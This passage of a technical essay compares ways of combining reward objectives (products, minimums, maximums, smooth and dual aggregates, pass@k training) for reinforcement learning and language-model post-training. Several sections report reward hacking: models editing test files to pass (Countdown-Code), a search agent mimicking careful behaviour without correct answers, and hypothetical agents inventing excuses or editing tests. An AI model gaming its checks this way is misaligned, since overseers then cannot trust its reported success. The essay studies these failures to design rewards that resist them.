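Correctness is a natural candidate for a gate, because a program can often test it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, wanted models to give correct answers that also resemble good examples. Their method trains a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell the examples from the first model's outputs. The reward is

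(1 if the output passes its tests, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that it is an example).

They compared this product with the sum of the same two terms. In a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference. Small edits tend to look like human fixes, so the discriminator encouraged them under either rule.

The choice mattered much more in Countdown-Code, where a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns its solution along with the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test. Another AI model wrote the examples, and 10% of them cheat. When Damani and colleagues trained models on the test result alone, more than 96% of outputs cheated, even with a KL penalty. With the product, only 1% did, and real accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

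The sum can encourage cheating. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating outputs a probability of 0 and honest ones 0.5, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Under the sum, cheating scores 1 and honesty scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Under the product, cheating scores 0 and honesty scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With the sum, cheating scores higher until honest attempts succeed more than half the time, and a model that learns to cheat first may never reach that rate.

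The product works only if the discriminator can recognize cheating. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator learned to recognize it once it had become common. If a cheating output could score well on both checks, multiplying the scores wouldn't help.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem in a model that answers questions by searching for information. The first reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Another rewarded answers based on the search results, and the other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

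In Verma's training run, the model could earn reward for looking like a careful researcher without finding the right answer. At step 500, about 26.8% of its answers exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Training later collapsed, with very long outputs, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the length limit.

Verma's solution was to make the behavior terms depend on correctness:

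reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × *B*.

*B* is the reward for using search results minus the three penalties, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The multiplier of *B* is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Correctness is therefore mandatory and good behavior is optional, as in Dujmović's partial absorption. Verma prefers this gradual gate to a hard one because an almost correct answer still gets some credit for good behavior.

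The formula also turns off the penalties when the answer is completely wrong, so such an answer gets a reward of 0 whether the model searched once or twenty times. If wasted searches are expensive, their penalty should stay outside the gate.

Verma warns that the gate can prevent learning on hard tasks. If F1 is near 0 for almost every answer, the model gets no reward for improving its behavior either. To address this *cold start*, Verma recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

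The comparison runs support the gate but don't show that every term is needed. A run without the gate kept training but did worse, and a run with a constant in place of the gate did worst of the reward designs that included behavior terms. Training on F1 alone also failed, and the model searched far too often. Verma's tests of removing one behavior term at a time are unfinished. The run without the reward for using search results ran out of memory, another is paused, and a third hasn't started.

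### One wrong step in a proof

A chain of reasoning seems a clear case for using the minimum score, since one false step can ruin a proof. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution, and developers combine the step scores to choose among solutions or to train a model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, give the example of finding a circle's radius when its area divided by its circumference is 20. The ratio is half the radius, so the radius is 40. One solution omitted the factor of 2 and reached 20. Their model gave its five steps scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.18 and 0.00. The minimum and the product are both 0, but the mean is 0.64 and the maximum is 1.00, the same as for a perfect solution.

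Training on step scores also requires deciding how much credit each step should get for what follows. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, often with later rewards discounted. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get 0.

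If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.2, with the mistake in the third, the usual sums without a discount are 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2. The first two steps therefore get positive credit even though they led to a wrong solution. The minimum rule gives −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0. In one of Cheng and colleagues' training examples, the first three steps only planned the solution. Training with the sum reinforced those steps and discouraged the wrong solution steps after them, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem.

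To use the minimum in existing software, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score *r* by a weight proportional to e^(−*r*/*T*) and add the results as usual. As *T* approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score. At *T* = 1, the mistaken step in the example above gets about 55% of the weight.

In tests on three language models, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum did about as well as training on whether the final answer was correct, and took about 30% as many steps. The best model, trained with the minimum plus correctness checks on 10% of the training problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

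Using the minimum didn't remove the need for other safeguards. Cheng and colleagues also saw reward hacking in which models wrote only one step or none. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a designer who uses it needs to give the model some other reason to show its work. To deal with the one-step case, Cheng and colleagues changed how they compared answers with one another.

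Unlike an average, a sum can keep growing as a model writes more steps that score well. If each step can score up to 1, nine steps can add up to 9, while the minimum and the average both stay between the lowest and highest step scores. So the collapse is good evidence against adding step scores, but it doesn't show that the minimum is better than an average.

Zhang and colleagues compared those two directly, though only for choosing among finished solutions. They had process reward models pick the best of 8 to 128 solutions to each problem and counted how often the chosen one had the right final answer. Over 54 combinations of models, datasets and training methods, the averages were:

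| Rule for combining step scores | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

The mean did slightly better than the minimum, and with the smallest scoring model and one source of solutions, even the maximum beat both. Zhang and colleagues kept the minimum anyway because a single error invalidates a proof. That reason is sound if the goal is a valid proof, but their test accepted any solution with the right final answer, even if a step was wrong.

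Errors in the step scores are another reason to use the mean. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct ten-step proof has a 40% chance of receiving at least one wrong low score. Taking the minimum would then give the whole proof a low score, while taking the mean would lower its score only a little.

Such errors are common when developers label steps automatically, as in the data that Zhang and colleagues used. To label a step, developers usually have a language model finish the solution from that point several times, and they check whether it reaches the right answer. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that this method mislabels both good and bad steps. A good step may look wrong because a weak model fails to finish the solution, and a bad step may look right because a strong model repairs the mistake.

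## Letting one objective suffice: maximum-like aggregates

Many machine objectives are alternatives, so achieving one is enough. A robot can recharge at either of two chargers, and a quiz answer is right if it matches any accepted answer. Similarly, a theorem needs only one valid proof, although every step of that proof must be valid. Combining alternatives with a minimum or an average can reward behavior that achieves none of them.

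Suppose a 10-meter corridor has a charger at each end, and a designer scores the robot's closeness to each charger as 1 − (*d*/10)², where *d* is the distance in meters. A robot at one end scores (1, 0), and a robot in the middle scores (0.75, 0.75). The middle has the higher minimum (0.75 versus 0) and the higher average (0.75 versus 0.5), so an optimizer using either rule will park the robot halfway between the chargers, where its battery will die. An optimizer using the maximum will send the robot to a charger, because the maximum is 1 at the ends and 0.75 in the middle.

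Averaging can also reward hedging. Suppose a quiz accepts "Burma" or "Myanmar," and a program grades answers by F1, the measure of word overlap from Verma's experiment. "Burma" scores 1 against one accepted answer and 0 against the other, for an average of 0.5. "Burma Myanmar" scores 0.67 against each, so its average is 0.67. Under the maximum, "Burma" scores higher, with 1 against 0.67. The average also falls as the list of accepted answers grows. If ten accepted answers have no words in common, a perfect match to one of them averages only 0.1.

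### Formulas for OR

A power mean with a large *p* is a softer version of the maximum. Another is the OR that El Mabsout and colleagues build by De Morgan duality. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 fall short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.7. The harmonic mean of these shortfalls is 0.175, and subtracting it from 1 gives an OR of 0.825. Other ANDs have duals too, and the results differ:

| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 | Scores of 1 and 0 | Ten scores of 0.3 |
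|---|---|---|---|
| Average, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dual of the geometric mean | 0.74 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Power mean, *p* = 5 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Dual of the harmonic mean | 0.825 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Dual of the product | 0.93 | 1 | 0.97 |

If an objective is sufficient, a score of 1 on it should make the result 1. The duals do this, for the same reason that the original ANDs return 0 when any score is 0. A power mean with a finite *p* doesn't, and its result falls further below 1 as more unmet objectives are added. With ten objectives, one fully met and the others at 0, *p* = 5 gives only 0.63. Raising that to 0.99 takes a *p* of about 230.

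The dual of the product has a different problem, which is that many partly met objectives can add up to a score near 1. If a robot has gone 30% of the way to each of ten chargers, it still hasn't recharged, but this rule gives it a score of 0.97. The formula is right when the scores are probabilities instead of fulfillments. Ten independent attempts that each have a 30% chance of success will produce at least one success 97% of the time.

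### Specializing, and the importance of the starting point

Under a maximum-like rule, an optimizer gains most by improving the objective with the higher score. With scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the power mean with *p* = 5 has marginal weights of 0.87 and 0.01. Their ratio is 81, or 3⁴, because one score is three times the other. The dual of the harmonic mean has marginal weights of 1.53 and 0.03. Their ratio is 49, or 7², because the lower score's shortfall from 1 is seven times the higher score's.

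The two rules differ more at the start of training, when all scores are low. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the power mean still gives the higher-scoring objective 81 times the weight of the other, while the dual gives it only 1.65 times the weight because the shortfalls are 0.7 and 0.9. The dual therefore leaves more time to develop both alternatives before optimization focuses on one, which helps if the designer doesn't know in advance which will work better.

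Once an optimizer starts to specialize, a small early lead can decide which objective it pursues, as happened in El Mabsout and colleagues' simulation of competing objectives. This is fine if the alternatives are equally good, but not if the leading one has a lower maximum score. Suppose the charger at the left end of the corridor can fill the battery only to 60%. At *x* meters from the left end, the left charger scores 0.6 × (1 − *x*/10) and the right one scores *x*/10. The scores are equal at 3.75 meters. A robot that starts left of that point and improves the maximum in small steps will go left and stop at 0.6, although it could have reached 1 at the right end. A designer can reduce this risk by training from several starting points and keeping the best result.

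### Combining skills that a system has already learned

Another way to avoid early specialization is to train a separate skill for each alternative and combine the skills afterward. In *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019) report that it was hard to train one policy to pursue several alternatives. The policy became extremely random when they encouraged exploration too much, and quickly settled on one alternative when they encouraged it too little.

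Each of their skills is a *Q-function*, which estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterward. To pursue A or B, the agent takes the higher of the two Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest result. This is optimal under two conditions. The tasks must differ only in how they reward the final state, and every action must have a predictable effect. The agent is then choosing a route with a known end, and the order of the two maximums doesn't matter:

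best route for (A or B) = the better of (best route for A) and (best route for B).

The equation can fail when actions have random effects, because the average of a maximum can be higher than the maximum of the averages. Van Niekerk and colleagues give an example with red, purple and blue end states, where the agent should reach purple or blue. The first action leads to purple 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The second swaps the chances of purple and blue. The third leads to purple or blue with equal probability and never to red. The three actions have values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 under the purple skill, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 under the blue skill. The higher values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, so the agent chooses one of the first two actions and succeeds 90% of the time, even though the third would always succeed.

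They tested the method in a simple video game with squares and circles in three colors. After learning to collect purple objects and blue objects separately, the agent could collect "purple or blue" without more training, and it took the shortest path to any suitable object. A softer maximum let them weight the skills, so that the agent collected more beige squares or more purple circles depending on the weights. The weights lose their influence as the rule approaches a hard maximum.

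AND was harder. Van Niekerk and colleagues averaged the Q-values for "blue" and "square" to get an agent that collects the blue square. This worked fairly well, except that the agent behaved poorly near beige squares. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) point out in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* that when rewards are averaged, the agent is wrongly rewarded for end states that satisfy only one of the tasks.

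Taking the minimum of ordinary Q-values doesn't work either, because each Q-function describes only the most rewarding end state for its own task. Suppose a robot can go to a charging station 2 steps away, a repair station 2 steps away, or a station 6 steps away that offers both. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, a suitable station adds 2, and an unsuitable one subtracts another 0.1. The best value is 1.8 for both charging, at the charging station, and repairs, at the repair station. The minimum is therefore 1.8, but no single station provides that much for both tasks.

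Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with *extended* Q-functions, which store a separate value for every possible end state:

| Station | Charging task | Repair task | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging only | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Repairs only | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 | **1.4** |

For AND, the robot takes the minimum for each station and goes to the station with the highest result, which is the one that offers both. OR uses the maximum instead, and NOT swaps the suitable and unsuitable stations. "A and B" here means one end state that satisfies both tasks, so the system can't express "charge at one station, then get repairs at another."

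In a small four-room world, the agent learned two tasks, reaching a top room and reaching a left room. It could then perform all 16 combinations that AND, OR and NOT can produce from them. With 40 goals, it needed seven base tasks, while the earlier method, which handled only OR, needed 40. The guarantee again requires predictable actions and tasks that differ only in their final rewards, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the method still worked almost perfectly in experiments that broke these conditions.

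Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) later simplified the method. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, they prove that two extended Q-functions are enough for any number of goals if actions are predictable and each goal is either wanted or unwanted. One covers the task in which every goal is wanted, and the other the task in which none is. For a new task, the agent uses the first function's values for the wanted goals and the second's for the rest. AND and OR then become operations on lists of goals, so the agent doesn't need to take a minimum or maximum of learned values. In their experiments, learning more base tasks didn't improve final performance.

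They also show that random effects can make exact composition impractical. In some environments, every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action, and with 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets. For cases where exact composition fails, *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on the value of the combined task. It also derives a limit on how much an agent loses by using the combined skills without further training.

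*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the algebra is also limited because it is designed to find the shortest path to a goal. A requirement such as "never cross the wet floor" concerns the path, so a list of acceptable end states can't express it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe an extension called Skill Machines that tracks broken constraints and carries out combined skills in sequence.

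### One success or five

Repeated attempts at a task are also alternatives if one success is enough. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,
pass^*k* = probability that all *k* attempts succeed = *p*ᵏ.

For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 16.8%.

Pass@*k* is the right measure when failed attempts do little harm and something, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can identify a successful one. If a user has to choose one of the five answers at random, the chance of success is still 70%. Pass^*k* is the right measure when every attempt has consequences. For example, an agent that issues refunds to five customers needs to get all five right.

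The formulas apply to one problem at a time, so an average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure. If a model solves 70% of problems every time and the rest never, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%. For an average success rate of 70%, pass@5 can be anywhere from 70% to 99.8%, and pass^5 anywhere from 16.8% to 70%.

To estimate pass@*k*, evaluators can run *n* attempts at a problem and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. If 7 of 10 attempts succeed, 3 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 42/45, or 93%. Both attempts succeed in 21 of the 45 pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 47%.

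### Training for the best of several attempts

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each attempt separately, which improves pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) trains for pass@*k* by rewarding each attempt according to the groups of *k* attempts it belongs to. Suppose a model makes four attempts and *k* is 2. A successful attempt gets a reward of 0.5. A failed attempt gets 0.5 times the share of the other three attempts that succeeded, because a successful partner would make the pair a success. A success therefore earns 0.33 more than a failure if one attempt succeeds, 0.17 more if two do, and no more if three do. In the last case every pair already contains a success, so turning the one failure into a success would add nothing.

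For graded rewards, they maximize *max@k*, the expected value of the highest reward among *k* attempts. This encourages risk-taking. In one of their examples, the reward rises as a number approaches 1 but drops to 0 if the number exceeds 1. With a larger *k*, the best policy aims closer to 1. A larger share of attempts then overshoots and earns nothing, but there is a better chance that at least one lands just below 1. This is a concern if a failed attempt can do damage.

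Walder and Karkhanis compared ordinary training with training for the best of eight attempts. The results, in percent, were:

| Model and test | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, best of 8 | pass@16, ordinary | pass@16, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
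| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and coding, training for the best of eight attempts raised pass@16 but lowered pass@1. On the puzzles, which were very hard for these models, it greatly improved both. Ordinary training had stalled there, with Gemma solving only 12% of the training puzzles at least once, compared with 84% under the new method. Walder and Karkhanis think their method helped by encouraging the models to explore. In one experiment, they avoided the loss in pass@1 by training for the best of eight for the first 1,500 steps and for single attempts after that. The final model did better than the ordinarily trained model at every *k* above 1 and no worse on single attempts.

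Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why pass@1 can fall. For any single prompt, raising the success rate *p* improves both measures, so the two goals never conflict. But training for pass@*k* multiplies the weight of each prompt by

*k*(1 − *p*)^(*k*−1).

With *k* = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one millionth at 90%. Almost all the weight goes to hard prompts, and changes that improve the model on those prompts can make it worse on easy ones.

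Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 10% to 12% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 85%. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 48.5%, but pass@8 rises from 57% to 64% on the hard prompt and stays above 99.99% on the easy one. The update therefore improves average pass@8 even though single attempts now fail more often. Barakat and colleagues note that single attempts still matter, because extra attempts take time and money and many prompts have no reliable checker.

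*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a new estimator for max@*k* that keeps the average *advantage* at zero to make training more stable. An attempt's advantage is how much better it did than expected.

### The order of AND and OR

When a formula contains both a minimum and a maximum, their order matters. Suppose a household robot has one plan that feeds the cat but doesn't water the plants, scoring (1, 0), and another that does the opposite, scoring (0, 1). There are two ways to combine the scores:

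best plan, judged by its worst-met need: max(min(1, 0), min(0, 1)) = 0,
worst-met need, using the best plan for each: min(max(1, 0), max(0, 1)) = 1.

The answer should be 0 if the robot can carry out only one plan, because neither plan meets both needs, and 1 if it can carry out both. The calculation for one plan never gives a higher result than the calculation for both, so using the second by mistake makes a design look better than it is. Taking the minimum of ordinary Q-values caused this error in the three-station example, giving 1.8 instead of 1.4.

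The delivery rule from earlier, min(max(van, drone), intact), is safe when there is one parcel. Now suppose the sender dispatches one copy by van and another by drone. The van delivers a crushed parcel, while the drone gets stuck on a roof with an intact one. If the designer takes the best score for arrival and the best score for condition, both are 1, and so is their minimum. But the customer has only a crushed parcel. The condition has to be part of each alternative:

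max(min(van arrives, van's parcel intact), min(drone arrives, drone's parcel intact)) = 0.

The same applies when a language model writes several answers and a judge scores them with a rubric. If five answers each meet a different one of five criteria, taking the best score for each criterion gives a perfect result even though every answer fails the other four. The judge should combine each answer's scores across the criteria before choosing the best answer.

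Sometimes the more generous order is what the designer wants. A company might make a few versions of an advertisement for many audiences, or train a few models for many kinds of data. Each audience needs only one version that suits it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Few for Many*, developed *Tchebycheff set scalarization* for such problems. Written with fulfillments, the method looks for a small set of solutions that maximizes

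min over objectives (max over solutions in the set (score)).

Lin and colleagues write the rule for costs, where lower is better, so the minimum and maximum are swapped. With one solution, the rule is an ordinary minimum over objectives. With at least as many solutions as objectives, each objective can have its own specialized solution.

They tested the method on sets of 128 randomly generated cost functions. One of the methods they compared it with, *sum-of-minimum*, also uses the best solution for each objective but minimizes the average cost instead of the worst. Another was ordinary Tchebycheff scalarization, which finds each solution separately by minimizing its worst cost under random weights. The average results over 50 runs were:

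| Method | Worst cost, 3 solutions | Average cost, 3 solutions | Worst cost, 5 solutions | Average cost, 5 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tchebycheff | 4.44 | 0.80 | 3.56 | 0.58 |
| Sum-of-minimum | 1.86 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Tchebycheff set, hard | 1.02 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Tchebycheff set, smooth | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The smooth version replaces the hard minimum and maximum with formulas that give every score some weight. Its worst cost was the lowest in both cases. With three solutions, sum-of-minimum had a slightly lower average cost than the smooth version, but its worst cost was three times as high.

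Smoothing also fixes a weakness of the hard version. Only the worst-met objective affects the hard result, so a set can be optimal even if some of its solutions are needlessly bad at the other objectives. Under the smooth version with positive weights, no solution in an optimal set can be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

A good result for the set of solutions helps only if the right solution is used for each objective. An advertiser who doesn't know which audience is watching can't choose the best version for it, and the cat will still go hungry if the robot picks the wrong plan.

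### When the easiest alternative wins

An optimizer that needs to meet only one objective will tend to pick the one that takes the least effort. In the video game, this meant going to the nearest purple or blue object, which was what van Niekerk and colleagues wanted. This tendency is dangerous when an objective is easy because the system can appear to meet it without doing so.

In the Countdown-Code experiments by Damani and colleagues, the reward worked as an OR, although the designers never wrote one. A model could pass the test by solving the task or by cheating and changing the test file. When the test result was the only reward, nearly all outputs cheated.

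An OR is more vulnerable to such cheating than an AND because the system has to fool only one check. Suppose a system has an independent 10% chance of finding a way to fool each of five checks. It then has a 41% chance of fooling at least one, but only a 0.001% chance of fooling all five. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a trick that works on one check often works on similar ones.

Training for pass@*k* may add to the problem. The formula of Barakat and colleagues gives the most weight to prompts that the model almost never passes. If a prompt has no valid solution, only outputs that the checker wrongly accepts can pass. With *k* = 8, such a prompt would get almost eight times its normal weight, so a rare cheat could have a large influence on training.

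Designers can also create an easy alternative by offering a reasonable fallback. Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or explain why no fix is possible. If a convincing explanation scores 1, the agent has no reason to attempt a difficult fix. If the explanation scores at most 0.3, an agent that has to choose between them will do better to attempt the fix whenever its chance of success is above 30%. It could still earn 0.3 by giving up on a hard bug and inventing an excuse, so the fallback needs a check of its own:

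max(fix passes the tests, 0.3 × min(explanation is clear, reviewer confirms that no fix is possible)).

The tests need protection too, since an agent that can edit them has a third alternative worth a full point.

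## Choosing how strict the aggregate should be

When every objective must be met, maximizing the lowest score prevents high scores on other objectives from making up for a low one, but it also makes learning harder. Improving the scores from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9) doesn't change the aggregate, because the lowest score is still 0.2. If both scores are 0.2, raising only one doesn't change the aggregate either, so a system that learns by trying small changes has to find one that improves both at once.

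When one objective is unattainable, a strict aggregate can fail to distinguish between options that differ on the others. Suppose a robot vacuum should clean the floor silently, but its motor keeps the silence score at 0.1. Under the minimum, cleaning 20% of the floor and cleaning all of it both score 0.1. The geometric mean separates them, at 0.14 and 0.32, but if the silence score is exactly 0, it also gives every option 0. Leximin would still rank the cleaner floor higher. A simpler remedy is to redefine the silence scale so that 1 means as quiet as a vacuum can be.

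With pass-or-fail scores, the minimum gives most attempts a 0. If a language model's answers meet each of ten requirements 70% of the time, independently, only 2.8% of answers meet all ten. There is an 80% chance that all eight answers in a set score 0, and GRPO learns nothing from identical rewards. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends keeping partial credit, so that rewards differ whenever answers differ in quality. But *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) warns that rewarding the fraction of requirements met is ambiguous, because two answers can meet entirely different halves of the list and get the same reward.

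### Shadow-lifting

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studied this problem in robots that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements over time, such as "visit both areas every four seconds." A behavior gets a positive score if it satisfies the requirement and a negative score if it violates it. The traditional scoring uses a minimum for "and" and "always," and a maximum for "eventually." The minimum depends only on the lowest score, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call the *shadowing problem*.

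Their remedy is a property called *shadow-lifting*. An aggregate *A* has it if, whenever all the scores equal the same nonzero number,

∂*A*/∂*x*ᵢ > 0 for every objective *i*.

Starting from a tie, raising any one score must therefore raise the aggregate. For positive scores, every power mean with a finite *p* meets this condition, because each score's marginal weight at a tie is 1/*n*. The hard minimum does not meet it. The definition covers only ties, so it doesn't require the aggregate to rise when the scores go from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9). *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger version in which raising any score must always raise the aggregate.

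Ordinary logic doesn't have the shadow-lifting property. As *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes, if one statement is false, "both are true" is false whether or not the other is true. Shadow-lifting helps learning, but a designer can give it up without misrepresenting what "and" means.

Varnai and Dimarogonas built a rule with this property that also keeps the sign of the minimum, so a positive result still means that every requirement holds. However, raising a score can lower the result. At the strictness they used, scores of −1 and −1 give −1. Raising the second score to −0.5 improves the result to −0.93, but raising it further to 1 lowers the result to almost −1 again. They show that any rule with all the properties they wanted must sometimes penalize an improvement.

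One test of the new rule used a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two areas. The robot could be drawn toward either of two routes, one of which was too fast for it to follow. In successful runs, the new rule satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum did. Without initial guidance, however, the minimum led to a feasible route in 84% of 25 runs, and the new rule in only 60%. With slight guidance, both succeeded every time. Credit for partial progress sped up learning, but it also seems to have drawn the robot toward the route it couldn't follow.

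Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers to obey logical constraints, then used a verification program to check whether each constraint held for every slightly altered version of a test image. On a task about the visible faces of dice, the program verified 14.7% of cases for their own shadow-lifting rule, 10.6% for Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule and 2.9% for the plain minimum and maximum, with wide variation between runs. On a constraint that separated clothing from footwear, it verified 87.2% for their own rule and 25.8% for Varnai and Dimarogonas's.

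These results don't isolate the effect of shadow-lifting because the rules also used different score ranges, as Flinkow and colleagues point out. Among the rules on the 0-to-1 range, the minimum, a smooth approximation of it, and a product did about equally badly on the dice task, at 2.9% to 3.4%.

### What a softer rule gives up

Moving from the minimum toward the average makes improvements on stronger objectives count for more. It also lets those improvements pay for losses on weaker ones:

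| Rule | Aggregate of (0.9, 0.3) | Gain from raising (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.9) | Drop from 0.3 that a rise from 0.9 to 1 can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Power mean, *p* = −5 | 0.34 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns fall together because both measure how much the stronger score counts. At *p* = −5, the weaker objective is almost fully protected, but random variation between attempts could easily hide a gain of 0.0004. The harmonic mean still gives a usable signal and allows only a small trade. The drops in the last column are small partly because the stronger score had only 0.1 left to gain. With more objectives, more scores can rise to offset a loss, so the guaranteed worst score falls and the designer needs a lower *p*.

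### The smooth minimum and its error

The smooth minimum that Gao and colleagues used for negative scores, −(1/*k*) log(e^(−*kx*₁) + … + e^(−*kxₙ*)), only approximates the true minimum. The largest term in the sum comes from the lowest score. The sum is at least as large as that term and at most *n* times as large. Taking logarithms gives the error bound stated in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020):

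minimum − (log *n*)/*k* ≤ smooth minimum ≤ minimum.

A larger *k* makes the rule more accurate but brings back the shadowing problem. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with ten scores requires a *k* of at least (log 10) / 0.05, or about 46. A score 0.6 above the lowest then gets about a trillionth of the lowest score's weight. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes that a large *k* can also make the calculation numerically unstable.

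The smooth minimum also lowers tied scores. With *k* = 10, two scores of 0.3 give 0.23 instead of 0.3. Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no shadow-lifting rule for two numbers can leave tied scores unchanged and also give the same result however three or more scores are grouped. Power means leave tied scores unchanged, but their result depends on the grouping, which is why parentheses matter in Fulfillment Priority Logic.

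The smooth minimum errs on the cautious side because it is never above the true minimum. A smooth maximum built the same way is never below the true maximum, so it can indicate success where there was none. Suppose a robot must enter an area at some point but stays just outside, scoring −0.05 at each of twenty moments. With *k* = 10, the smooth maximum is −0.05 + (log 20)/10, or about 0.25, which counts as success. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) derives conditions for the same error in requirements of the form "keep doing A until B." Subtracting (log *n*)/*k* from the smooth maximum prevents false successes, but it can also make real successes count as failures.

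### When partial credit slows training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can hold a model back. In a simplified version of their analysis, training pushes a model toward each output at a rate of

(the output's probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model gives a half-right answer 30% of the time, a fully right answer 1% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. If the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.16. The push toward the half-right answer is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the push toward the right one is 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, about a twelfth as large. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If half-right answers get no reward, training pushes the model only toward the right answer. This works only if the model sometimes produces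 the right answer, so it doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

A strict gate also did better in *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026), which trained a model to write reusable programs for solving optimization problems. The usual reward required a solution to satisfy every constraint. Replacing this gate with a penalty of 0.15 per violation lowered the average pass rate to 57.40%. Lv and colleagues found that hard gates did worse than a plain sum, perhaps because their language-model judge was less reliable than the simulator *Beyond Inference-Time Search* used to report violations.

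*ScopeIF* (2026) keeps partial credit but limits it. If an answer fully meets *m* of *N* requirements, and the unmet ones have an average partial score of *g*, the reward is (*m* + *g*)/*N*. With ten requirements, an answer that meets seven and nearly meets the rest earns less than 0.8, while one that meets eight earns at least 0.8. An answer that fully meets more requirements therefore always earns a higher reward, regardless of partial credit. The rule treats all requirements as interchangeable, so an answer can miss a mandatory one and still earn a high reward.

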